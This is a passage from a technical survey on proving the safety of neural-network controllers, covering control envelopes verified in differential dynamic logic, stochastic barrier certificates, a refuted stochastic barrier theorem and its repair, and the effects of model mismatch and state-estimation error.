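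Rounding can also affect the verifier. Interval arithmetic stays sound if the software always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, but ordinary linear-programming solvers and graphics-card code do not do this. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the hole in their certificates to floating-point tolerances. Hyperlyve also skips any linear piece whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a set tolerance, so it would miss a violation confined to such a piece. Their proof that the method is sound and complete assumes that it finds every piece.

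While the machine is running, rounding errors matter only in the networks its computer evaluates. With a Lyapunov certificate, that means only the controller, because the Lyapunov function V is used only in the proof. The controller's rounding errors act like a small error e in the input u. For dynamics f(x) + g(x)u, this error changes dV/dt by ∇V·g(x)e. If V decreases at a rate of at least 0.01 and ∇V·g(x) never exceeds 10 in size, the proof tolerates controller errors of up to 0.001, far more than rounding normally causes. Near the target, the rate of decrease falls below any fixed margin, so the proof again guarantees only convergence to a small set. A safety filter also evaluates the barrier function h. If the computed value of h can be wrong by up to δ, the filter has to stop the machine at h = δ instead of h = 0.

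## Proving that a network obeys a controller already proved safe

Some machines don't need a trained certificate because engineers already know the safe set. For example, the car in front of a wall can stop in time exactly when v² ≤ 2bd. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses such results to verify neural controllers. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a rule that permits many actions in each state and a proof that every controller obeying the rule is safe for unlimited time. A verifier then checks that the network chooses only permitted actions. If it does, the proof also covers the network.

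### The rule and its proof

Such a permissive rule is known as a control envelope. The running example in the paper is adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, w the speed at which the gap closes, and a the acceleration of the car behind, which ranges from −B (full braking) to A. The controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other acceleration only if

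2B(p − Tw − ½T²a) > (w + Ta)²

This is essentially Platzer's test from the first section, which checks that full braking from the next decision onwards would still prevent a collision. A further condition covers the case where the gap is smallest partway through the interval.

If B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and the closing speed is 10 m/s, a car with a 12 m gap may accelerate at up to about 4.7 m/s². At 11 m it must brake at least slightly, at 10.5 m it must brake harder than about 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m it must brake fully.

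Teuber and his co-authors write the envelope and the physics together in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations as well as ordinary commands. The cruise control program is a loop. In each pass, the controller picks any permitted acceleration, and the cars then move for at most T seconds according to dp/dt = −w and dw/dt = a. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. The safety claim is

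(p > 0 and w² ≤ 2Bp) → [(control; motion)*] p > 0

where the star stands for any number of passes, so the claim has no time limit. Its proof needs a loop invariant, a property that holds at the start, implies safety and survives each pass. Here the starting condition itself works. It describes the same set as h ≥ 0 for the car and the wall, with the gap in place of the distance. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the argument, including the steps about differential equations. B, A and T can stay symbols, so one proof covers cars with different brakes.

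### From the rule to a condition on the network

A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a plain arithmetic formula, the controller monitor, which is true when a given action is permitted in a given state. The network N then has to meet one condition:

for all p and w with p > 0 and w² ≤ 2Bp, the monitor is true for a = N(p, w)

This condition contains no differential equations, so the verifier only has to examine the network's inputs and outputs. The condition covers only states inside the invariant, because the car never leaves those states. To extend the safety proof to the network, Teuber and colleagues define a program that behaves exactly like the network and prove that each of its runs is also a possible run of the envelope.

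Networks usually learn from a limited range of states, so the method lets users restrict the check to that range. For cruise control, the range covers gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. The check discards every run that leaves the range, so the theorem does not cover a car that falls more than 100 behind and later catches up.

### Handling the polynomials

The condition contains squares and products, and it joins several cases with "or". Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a fixed layout. A second method from the same paper, Mosaic, bridges the gap in four steps:

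1. Enclose each polynomial between linear bounds. For w between 8 and 12, for example, w² lies above 20w − 100 and below 20w − 96.
2. Cut the input space into flat-sided tiles that do not overlap, and collect for each tile all the outputs that would be unsafe there.
3. Give the tiles to an ordinary verifier, which returns every region where the network might produce an unsafe output. A ReLU network is linear on each of these regions.
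4. Replace the network by that linear function and let an exact solver test the original polynomials. Regions that looked unsafe only because of the linear bounds drop out.

The last step makes Mosaic complete, meaning that it reports a violation exactly when one exists. The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For one of the collision avoidance networks below, the cases could have multiplied into 39 trillion combinations, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

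### Cruise control, and the tools with a time limit

The larger cruise control network, with four layers of 64 neurons, chose forbidden actions on about 3 percent of its inputs. One simulated run through a region of such inputs ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the regions Mosaic had found. The new network passed verification in 124 seconds, except in a small corner of the state space where the gap is below 0.08. A car can drive into that corner, so the guarantee without a time limit depends on a backup controller that brakes there.

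The modelled car can also brake and accelerate at up to 100, which would be about ten times the acceleration due to gravity if the units are metres and seconds. In the model, the car in front travels at a constant speed.

Four tools that follow the network and the physics together for a limited time did much worse, although they had to cover only 0.009 percent of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control interval. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict in any of 26 configurations.

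A time-bounded tool could in principle give an unlimited guarantee by proving that no run leaves the invariant within one interval. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, but it cannot represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out a strip of states along that edge, where a wrong action matters most. With one choice of settings, NNV then approved even the network known to crash, for gaps between 2 and 3. They also tested six general-purpose solvers that received the whole network as a formula, but none settled the question, and three were still running after 12 hours.

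### Airborne collision avoidance

The largest study concerns networks that encode the advice of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope and an invariant that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for this problem.

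The check covered every input in which the other aircraft is in level flight, the height difference is at most 8,000 feet, and 6 to 40 seconds remain before the possible collision. The results depend on which advisory the pilot received last.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 h |
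| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing as advised when the network's advice switches to a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact final step, because the linear bounds alone produced false alarms.

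The two positive results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and these two scenarios also have counterexamples when the other aircraft climbs or descends. The previous advisory also changes during an encounter, so an aircraft that starts in a proved scenario may move into one of the six others. The networks as a whole are therefore not guaranteed to be safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues did not run the time-bounded tools on this task.

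### A network with a clean test record

The follow-up study, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), drops the assumption that the car in front keeps a constant speed. It proves the safety of an envelope for driving in a single highway lane, where the front car may brake at any moment and the controlled car's reaction time and braking strength may vary within limits. The invariant requires the cars to stay at least a car length apart even if the front car brakes as hard as possible and the car behind brakes with only its guaranteed minimum strength. KeYmaera X checked the main safety proof in about 15 seconds.

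Neither of the two networks that Prebet and colleagues trained met the resulting condition. The first had 14,917 counterexample regions and crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard. They blame the training simulator, where other cars rarely brake hard. For the second network, they added random emergency braking to the training and started most runs inside the invariant. It then completed 1,000 hard-braking simulations without a crash, but the verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes under hard braking.

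A counterexample region does not always lead to a crash, because the envelope is designed for the worst behaviour of the other car. Simulations started in the first network's counterexample regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard.

The monitor is useful even when verification fails, because a computer can evaluate it at every decision while the car is driving and replace forbidden actions with braking, much as a safety filter does. This cut the first network's crash rate under hard braking from 99.6 percent to zero. The method requires a fallback action that is always available, which here is braking.

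The study also shows how easily the proved model and the actual system can differ. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 brakes by speeding up to 15. Prebet and colleagues had to change the configuration before their proof applied to the simulator's controls.

### Joining the two proofs

In VerSAILLE, one program proves the envelope safe and another checks the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that people then have to join the two results on paper, where they could miss a mismatch. Their language, Vehicle, lets the user state the condition on the network once. It sends the condition to a network verifier and exports it to any of four theorem provers,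 where the user proves that the whole system is safe if the network meets the condition.

They apply it to a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The drug concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe. The condition on the network is

C + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ C_safe, for every current concentration C between 0 and C_safe

When C has reached the limit, the network must therefore prescribe a dose of exactly zero. The proof, written in the theorem prover Rocq, covers any number of doses, provided that the time between doses is at least the time a single dose takes to peak. It models the body as a single compartment of blood. The proof assumes that the verifier's result about the network is correct, so an error in the verifier would undermine it.

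### When nobody has an envelope

All these proofs start from an invariant that was already known. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a case where none was available. The drone's dynamics were too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools. The study therefore replaced its goal of a proof without a time limit with two simpler tasks, one that ignored the overall dynamics and another that covered only a finite time.

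Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, search for an invariant set when the controller is fixed in advance, as it would be if a manufacturer submitted it to a regulator. The simplest candidate to check is a box, but few systems have an invariant box. The rotating plane in the first section, for instance, kept a disc invariant but not a square. Song, Wang and Yang therefore train an invertible network 𝒯 that changes the coordinates, so that a curved set in the original state space becomes a cube Q in the new one. If f is one step of the closed-loop system, the condition is

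𝒯(f(𝒯⁻¹(z))) is in Q for every z in Q

An ordinary verifier, α,β-CROWN, can check this. If it succeeds, the set 𝒯⁻¹(Q) is invariant by the usual induction.

The method found a set for all 45 controllers tested, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a planar aircraft with six state variables. The method of Yang and colleagues, with the controller frozen, found none for any of them. This comparison puts their method at a disadvantage, because it relies on adjusting the controller and tries to prove convergence, not just invariance.

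For the pendulum, the sets had a median area of 1.31, compared with 1.8 for the box that experts preferred. For the aircraft, their volume was only about 0.02 percent of the preferred box's. In three of the six variables they were on average at least as wide as the preferred box, but they filled only about 0.3 percent of the smallest box around them, so they must be thin and slanted or curved. The proof also covers only the moments at which the controller acts. Song and colleagues explain how to add a bound on the motion between those moments, but suggest that users can neglect it if the controller acts often enough.

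An engineer can read w² ≤ 2Bp and compare it with braking tests. With a learned change of coordinates, the engineer can only feed in a state and see whether the result lies in the cube. If the controller is retrained, the cruise control proof still holds and only the two-minute network check has to run again. A learned invariant set may no longer be valid after retraining, so it needs at least a new check and perhaps a new search.

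## What random disturbances do to an unlimited guarantee

In the proofs so far, the current state and the controller determine the next state exactly. Suppose instead that a controller halves a machine's deviation x from its target at every step, while gusts of wind add a random amount w:

x₊ = 0.5x + w

Without the wind, a machine that starts between −1 and 1 stays there forever. If the wind w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, gusts of any size are possible, though large ones are rare. Even from x = 0, a single gust pushes the machine out of the interval with probability p ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability is higher from every other state in the interval. The probability that the machine is still inside after k steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero, so the machine eventually leaves with probability one. A few medium gusts in a row usually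 push it out long before a single large one does. On average it leaves after roughly 67,000 steps, or about eleven minutes at 100 steps a second.

The same argument applies to any bounded safe set if the chance of leaving it in one step is at least some fixed positive number from every state in the set. This condition always holds when the dynamics are continuous and normally distributed noise acts on every state variable. For this reason, *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) bounds only the probability of failure within a set number of steps.

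### Certificates that fall on average

A barrier certificate for a random system uses a different scale from the earlier ones. The function B is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe states, and at every safe state it satisfies

E[B(x₊)] ≤ B(x)

where E is the average over the noise. Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) takes this condition as its standard definition.

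To see what the condition proves, imagine freezing the system as soon as it becomes unsafe. B still cannot rise on average, so its average after k steps is at most B(x₀), its value at the start. On every run that has become unsafe by then, B is at least 1, and on all other runs it is at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the probability that the system has become unsafe. Since B(x₀) does not depend on k,

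P(ever unsafe) ≤ B(x₀)

This guarantee has no time limit, but it gives a probability instead of a certainty. For the machine in the wind it is useless, because the machine is sure to leave, so any such B must be at least 1 at every starting state. Most certificates for noisy systems therefore let B grow by a small amount c per step, E[B(x₊)] ≤ B(x) + c. The same argument then gives

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT

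With B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the probability of failure is at most 0.11 over 1,000 steps. At 9,900 steps the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees any safety.

How long the bound remains useful depends on the choice of B. For the machine in the wind, B = x² gives E[B(x₊)] = 0.25x² + 0.04, so c = 0.04, and the bound reaches 1 after 25 steps even from x₀ = 0. With B = x⁸, c is about 0.0013 and the bound reaches 1 after about 770 steps. Both fall far short of the machine's average survival time of 67,000 steps. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops conditions that give an upper bound on the probability of safety, which helps show how much of such a gap comes from the certificate.

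### When c can be zero

Suppose the gusts are proportional to the deviation, so that x₊ = 0.5x + xw. Then E[x₊²] = (0.25 + 0.04)x² = 0.29x², and B = x² is a certificate with c = 0. A machine that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever leaving the interval. The noise w is still unbounded, but the chance of leaving in one step approaches zero as x approaches the target, so the argument that exit is certain no longer applies.

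An unbounded safe set can have the same effect. Let x₊ = x + d + w, where d > 0 is a steady drift, w is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the states x ≤ 0 are unsafe. The function B = e^(−2dx/σ²) has a constant expected value. For d = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a system that starts at x = 10 ever becomes unsafe with probability at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent, because the drift moves it away from the unsafe states faster than the noise is likely to bring it back.

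If the noise never exceeds a fixed size, some set may be invariant even under the worst disturbance. The barrier function B can then be 0 inside that set and 1 outside.

### A theorem that was false

For a time, control engineers had a theorem that seemed to avoid these limits. It concerns continuous time, where the usual model of noise is Brownian motion, a random path W whose change over a time s is normal with mean 0 and variance s. The system is

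dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + σ(x)dW

and a barrier function h changes at the average rate

μ = ∇h·(f + gu) + ½ tr(σᵀ∇²h σ)

Here ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives of h, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term appears because the effects on h of random pushes in opposite directions do not cancel if h is curved.

Clark stated in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) that a system starting in the safe set stays there for all time with probability one if the input always keeps μ ≥ −h(x), where μ is the average rate of change of h. This is the ordinary barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −h with the average rate in place of the exact one. Three later theorems in the paper depend on this result, including one for controllers with noisy sensors.

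*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a system that has no controller and whose state is a Brownian motion, dx = dW. The safe set is x ≥ 0, with h = x. The average rate μ is zero, so μ ≥ −h holds at every safe state, and by the theorem x should never become negative. But a Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative at any given later time with probability one half. If it starts at 1, it has reached 0 by time 1 with probability 32 percent and by time 100 with probability 92 percent.

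The mistake is in an induction. Clark's proof picks a small level θ and splits time at the moments when h crosses it, so h is alternately below and above θ. On each interval, the proof correctly shows that h stays above a simpler random process that rarely falls far. The induction then goes from one interval to the next, which covers all time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But once a Brownian path reaches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often in any period afterwards, however short. The later crossing times therefore all coincide, and the induction covers only the time up to the first moment when the path comes down to θ.

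Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result. Clark and Fan cite five papers by other groups that had used the false guarantee. Clark also wrote the original theorem.

### The repair and its price

The repaired version uses the reciprocal R = 1/h, which goes to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Clark's paper also had a theorem for such functions, whose proof used the same faulty induction, but So, Clark and Fan found a different proof. It resembles the argument for the bound with c. If R grows on average at a rate of at most b, then the probability that it reaches a level K by time t is at most (R(x₀) + bt)/K. This bound goes to zero as K grows, and the state cannot leave the safe set without R passing every level K, so the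 probability of leaving is zero.

Written in terms of h, the condition becomes

μ − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h)

where s is the strength of the noise in h, and α is strictly increasing and zero at zero. The new term s²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the average push away from the boundary must do so too. For the Brownian example, the push must be about 100 at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary and 1,000 at a distance of 0.001.

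Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, work through a case with a controller, dx = (x + u)dt + σdW, where the state must stay below 1. Without noise, the input only has to approach −1 at the boundary. With noise and h = 1 − x, the condition is

u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h

Their formula has 2σ²/h because they leave out the factor ½ in μ. For σ = 0.5, the controller must apply an input of about −26 at x = 0.99 and −251 at x = 0.999. Any real actuator reaches its limit before that. Nishimura and Hoshino conclude that a set generally stays invariant with probability one only if the noise vanishes at its boundary or the input diverges there.

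Unlimited inputs cannot guarantee safety if they grow too slowly as h approaches zero. Clark and Fan consider a push of γs²/hᵖ. If p is less than 1 and the noise never fades, h still reaches zero with positive probability, so an unbounded push such as 1/√h can fail. If p = 1, h never reaches zero as long as γ is at least ½.

Clark's original condition does give a weaker guarantee. If μ ≥ −kh for some k > 0, then e^(kt)h cannot fall on average before the system leaves the safe set. With H the largest value of h, it follows that

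P(safe until time T) ≥ (h(x₀)/H) e^(−kT)

This is the bound of Wang, Meng and colleagues, except that their exponent has H where the calculation gives k. For k = 1, the bound falls below 0.005 percent after ten time units, even from the safest starting state. They propose requiring μ ≥ 0 instead, which removes the decay. But at a peak of h inside the safe set, random motion can only lower h, so μ ≥ 0 fails there unless the noise vanishes in every direction in which h curves downward.

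### Training and checking neural supermartingales

The failure bound itself can serve as a training loss. Mathiesen and colleagues minimize

(1 − κ) × (violations) + κ(b₀ + cT)

where b₀ is the largest value of B over the starting states, and the violations are those of B ≥ 0 and of B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set. They evaluate each term at its worst over a small box around every sampled state, using bound propagation, and estimate the average over the noise from random draws. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls by 3 percent per epoch, so training first lowers the failure bound and later concentrates on making B valid.

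Checking the result is harder than for a system without noise, because E[B(x₊)] is an average of a network's output over infinitely many disturbances and has no simple formula. Mathiesen and colleagues divide both the state space and the noise into boxes and find a linear upper limit on B(x₊) for each pair of boxes. To average a linear function over a noise box, they need only the box's probability and the mean of the noise inside it, which have exact formulas for common distributions. Adding the results for all the noise boxes gives a guaranteed value of c, and branch-and-bound tightens it.

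The table gives the guaranteed probability of safety over the chosen horizon for networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and for polynomials of degree up to 15.

| System | Variables | Neural barrier | Best polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.99997 | 0.99976 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 0.992 | 0.681 |
| Simple car | 3 | 0.870 | no useful bound |

The networks took a few hours each, while the polynomial method needed only minutes for the linear system. To handle unbounded noise, Mathiesen and colleagues set B to zero outside the region they examine, so the bound covers runs that enter the marked unsafe set but not runs that leave the region.

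*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) instead checks a grid of states, using a limit on how fast the certificate can change. Mathiesen and colleagues consider this approach fast enough for large networks but usually very loose.

Simpler functions are also alternatives to networks for B. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox that can divide the safe set into cells and give B a constant value in each, which turns the search for the best B into a linear program. Everything outside the safe set counts as unsafe. On a pendulum and a four-variable unicycle model, this method ran up to a hundred times faster than the toolbox's polynomial search, and on the unicycle it found a useful bound where polynomials found none. The largest system tested is a linear quadrotor model with six variables.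 All of the more than 30 benchmarks cover only ten steps, over which even c = 0.01 adds only 0.1 to the failure bound.

In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) obtain a guarantee without a time limit for noise that vanishes at the target. If a Lyapunov function V falls on average everywhere in the set {V < ρ} except at the target, then with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/ρ, a system starting at x₀ stays in the set forever and converges to the target. They train V on a version of Zubov's equation with an added noise term, using 100 simulations per starting point as extra data, and check the result with dReal.

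The trained network violates the condition close to the target, so Su and colleagues use a quadratic function V there and the network W farther out. A trajectory must first reach the inner set {V < ρ₁} and then stay in the larger set {V < ρ₂} while it converges. With {W < β} as the outer region, the probability that both happen is at least

(1 − W(x₀)/β)(1 − ρ₁/ρ₂)

For a two-variable Van der Pol oscillator, the verified region is larger than those obtained with polynomial and quadratic functions. Noise can help in this example, since more than 10 percent of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged from a starting point outside the noiseless oscillator's region of attraction. Su and colleagues leave systems with many variables to future work.

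*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) builds the certificate from the value function used in reinforcement learning, V(s), which is the expected future reward from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If the controller earns a reward of 1 in each goal state and is sure to reach the goal within a bounded average time, V rises on average along the way, so 1/(1 − γ) − V is a supermartingale. The proof covers continuous states, but it requires a set that the system stays in with probability one at every step. Under unbounded additive noise, no bounded set meets this condition. The experiments use only finite grid worlds.

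In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) allow the probabilities to depend on unknown constants, such as a failure rate. They add these constants to the state as variables that never change, so one certificate covers every permitted value, and the controller can be a formula that includes the constants. Their certificates are polynomials rather than neural networks, and they test them on continuous random walks. The only earlier method they knew of for such systems with continuous states was limited to a fixed number of steps.

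## When the real system differs from the model

The certificate for the car in front of the wall assumes a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². Suppose wear has reduced it to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, h = 11 − 10²/(2 × 5) = 1, so the car counts as safe. But it actually needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 11) ≈ 3.5 m/s.

Under full braking, the model has dh/dt = 0, but the real car has dh/dt = −v + (v/5) × 4 = −0.2v. So h falls by 0.2 m for every metre the car travels, and drops from its initial 1 m to zero after 5 m.

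If the engineers assume 4 m/s² from the start, h becomes d − v²/8, which is −1.5 in this state, so the certificate correctly excludes it. This assumption also lowers the highest certified speed at each distance, √(2bd), by about 11 percent and shrinks the area of the certified set by the same share, even for a car with good brakes.

### How far h can fall

The same calculation works for any barrier function. Suppose the controller keeps dh/dt ≥ −αh in the model, with a constant rate α. The real velocity differs from the model's by an error of size at most δ, and the gradient of h is never longer than L. The error can then lower dh/dt by at most Lδ, so on the real system

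dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lδ

The right side is zero at h = −Lδ/α and positive below that level. So a system that starts with h ≥ 0 can leave the safe set, but h never falls below −Lδ/α. For L = 2, δ = 0.1 and α = 1, this lower bound is −0.2.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) gave an early result of this kind in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, studied errors that enter through the input. They call a system input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set stays invariant, where how much larger depends on the size of the error. To keep the original set h ≥ 0 invariant for the real system, a designer can require the stricter condition dh/dt ≥ −αh + Lδ in the model, provided that an allowed input can meet it.

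The bound −Lδ/α holds only if the controller also meets the model's condition where h is negative, which means making h rise again. The car cannot do this, because even in the model full braking only holds h constant. Its h is −1.2 when it hits the wall, and no choice of α would have stopped h from falling. The same problem arises for any h whose boundary already requires the actuators' full output.

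A second danger is an error whose effect grows with the state. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u, where x must stay at or below 2. With u = 0 the system is safe, since any positive x shrinks towards zero. But if the actual input is 1 instead of 0, then dx/dt = 2 at x = 2, and x grows without limit. No fixed δ covers this error, because it adds x² to the velocity.

Their remedy is an extra input that is strong wherever the input has a strong effect on h. Here it is u = −x². With h = 2 − x and an input error d, this gives

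dh/dt = x + x⁴ − x²d ≥ x − d²/4

because x⁴ − x²d + d²/4 is a square. It follows that h never falls below −d²/4. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds a tuning function ε, which makes the limit −εd²/(4α). A small ε near the boundary keeps the violation small, but the extra input is proportional to 1/ε, so it requires stronger actuators.

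For a Lyapunov function, model error can break the decrease condition near the centre of the set rather than at its edge. If dV/dt ≤ −κV in the model and the gradient of V has norm at most L, then dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lδ on the real system, so V still decreases wherever V > Lδ/κ. Every level set {V ≤ c} with c above that value remains invariant, as long as it lies inside the region where the conditions hold. The system is now guaranteed to converge only to the set V ≤ Lδ/κ, not to the target itself. With the same numbers and κ = 1, that set is V ≤ 0.2.

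A verifier can check such a set directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a condition for a level set of V to be invariant under every disturbance in a given box. The verifier treats the disturbance as additional variables and checks all combinations of state and disturbance.

### Small errors over unlimited time

In the rotating plane of the first section, a disc around the centre is invariant because rotation preserves distances. Suppose the real system also expands the plane by 0.1 percent at each step. After ten steps a point is only 1 percent further out than the model predicts, so a ten-step proof with a modest margin would still be correct. But a point that starts halfway to the edge of the disc leaves it after 694 steps, and starting closer to the centre only delays the exit. The bound −Lδ/α avoids this accumulation because the controller,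 unlike the rotation, pushes back harder the further h falls.

The limit δ also has to hold at every state the system may ever visit, including states where nobody has measured the error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that measurements alone cannot establish such a limit. They study fixed sequences of inputs over a limited number of steps, but their construction also applies to invariance proofs. It starts from a state that the system will visit and that has no measurement nearby. One version of the dynamics adds a bump of height a at that state, and another subtracts the same bump. The bump fades to zero before the nearest measurement, so both versions fit the data equally well. After one step from that state, however, they are 2a apart, and a can be arbitrarily large. A method that is correct for both versions must either refuse to certify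 or return an infinitely wide range of possible states.

The solution is to assume a limit on how fast the model error can change from one state to the next. Two measurements can refute this assumption if they differ by more than it allows, but no finite number of measurements can confirm it. In one experiment, the real error changed about 32 times as fast as the limit allowed, but the measurements did not contradict the limit, and the method certified a plan that ran into an obstacle.

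More data can make an error bound less reliable if the data come from the wrong states. Huang and colleagues tested a baseline that fits one error bound to all measurements of a simulated car with six state variables. On plans through unmeasured regions, its predicted ranges contained 42 percent of the real trajectories with 25 measurements and only 4.5 percent with 400. The added measurements narrowed the bound but did not cover the states these plans pass through. With a correct limit on the error's rate of change, their own method did not certify most such plans. It certified 49 percent of the safe plans that stayed near the data with 25 measurements and 98 percent with 400.

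### Wrong parameters and missing dynamics

When masses, friction coefficients and brake strengths enter the dynamics linearly, as they often do, a certificate can cover a whole range of their values. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, list the extreme combinations of parameters and require a single input that meets the certificate's condition for all of them. The condition is linear in the parameters for a given state and input, so it also holds for every combination in between. The safety filter needs one constraint for each extreme combination.

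Dawson, Qin and colleagues trained such certificates and simulated the controllers with randomly varied parameters. The Segway, the satellite and the three-dimensional quadrotor were always safe. A planar quadrotor flying among obstacles was safe 83 percent of the time. A robust predictive controller was safe at most 53 percent of the time on the planar quadrotor and 21 percent on the Segway, but it had to use linearized models. The theorem does not cover the trained controllers, because their certificates violate the condition at a sparse set of states. The researchers argue that such small violations cause only temporary overshoots, and concede that good simulations do not replace verification.

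*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN. It tests a pendulum whose actual torque may differ from the command by up to 25 percent at any moment, a range that would cover brakes that deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The verifier certified a region of angles and speeds with an area of 6.0, which grew to 7.1 after further training of the certificate. An older method based on matrix inequalities certified 0.80. The paper's region is smaller than the one it certifies for an external disturbance, because the proof has to hold for every pendulum in the permitted range.

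A filter can still help without a proof. Vamsi and colleagues trained their race-car filter at a friction coefficient of 1.0, then lowered the friction in the simulator without retraining. At 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle courses, and the filtered car on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 courses and the filtered car on 1. The filter had to relax its barrier condition in about 1 percent of control steps, compared with 0.16 percent at the original friction, so the model error weakened its theoretical protection.

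Some errors arise because the model leaves out a variable. Suppose the car's brakes have full strength but respond only after 0.2 seconds. At 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, the car travels 2 m before it starts to slow down. It then needs 10 m to stop but has only 9 m left, so it hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. Treating the delay as a general error δ would be far too pessimistic, because the acceleration is off by 5 m/s² for only a fifth of a second. Subtracting the distance travelled during the delay from the distance to the wall, or adding the brake pressure to the state, works better. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also separates late or limited execution of an action from a wrong prediction of its effect, because the two need different fixes.

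A controller that passes formal verification can still perform badly on hardware. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), only formally verified policies ran on a real cart-pole. One trained by standard deep reinforcement learning was severely unstable at 100 control steps per second. A policy trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights, balanced the pole reliably at 50 and 100 steps per second. Policies that added a learned correction to a model-based controller transferred worse, although they had done better in a simulation with little mismatch.

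### Wrong state estimates and delayed decisions

Even if the model is correct, the controller may apply it to the wrong state. Kolathaya and Ames recall experiments in which small sensing errors made cars cross the edge of narrow lanes, and others in which delays in sensing and actuation made robots collide.

Let c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + αh(x), so that the barrier condition is c ≥ 0. The safety filter enforces this at the estimated state. If the estimate is off by at most ε, and c changes by at most M per unit of distance for every allowed input, then c is at least −Mε at the true state. The earlier argument now gives

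h ≥ −Mε/α

For the car, an error in speed has a larger relative effect than an error in distance, because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. If the speedometer reads 10 m/s when the car is moving at 10.5 m/s, the car needs 11.0 m to stop instead of 10 m.

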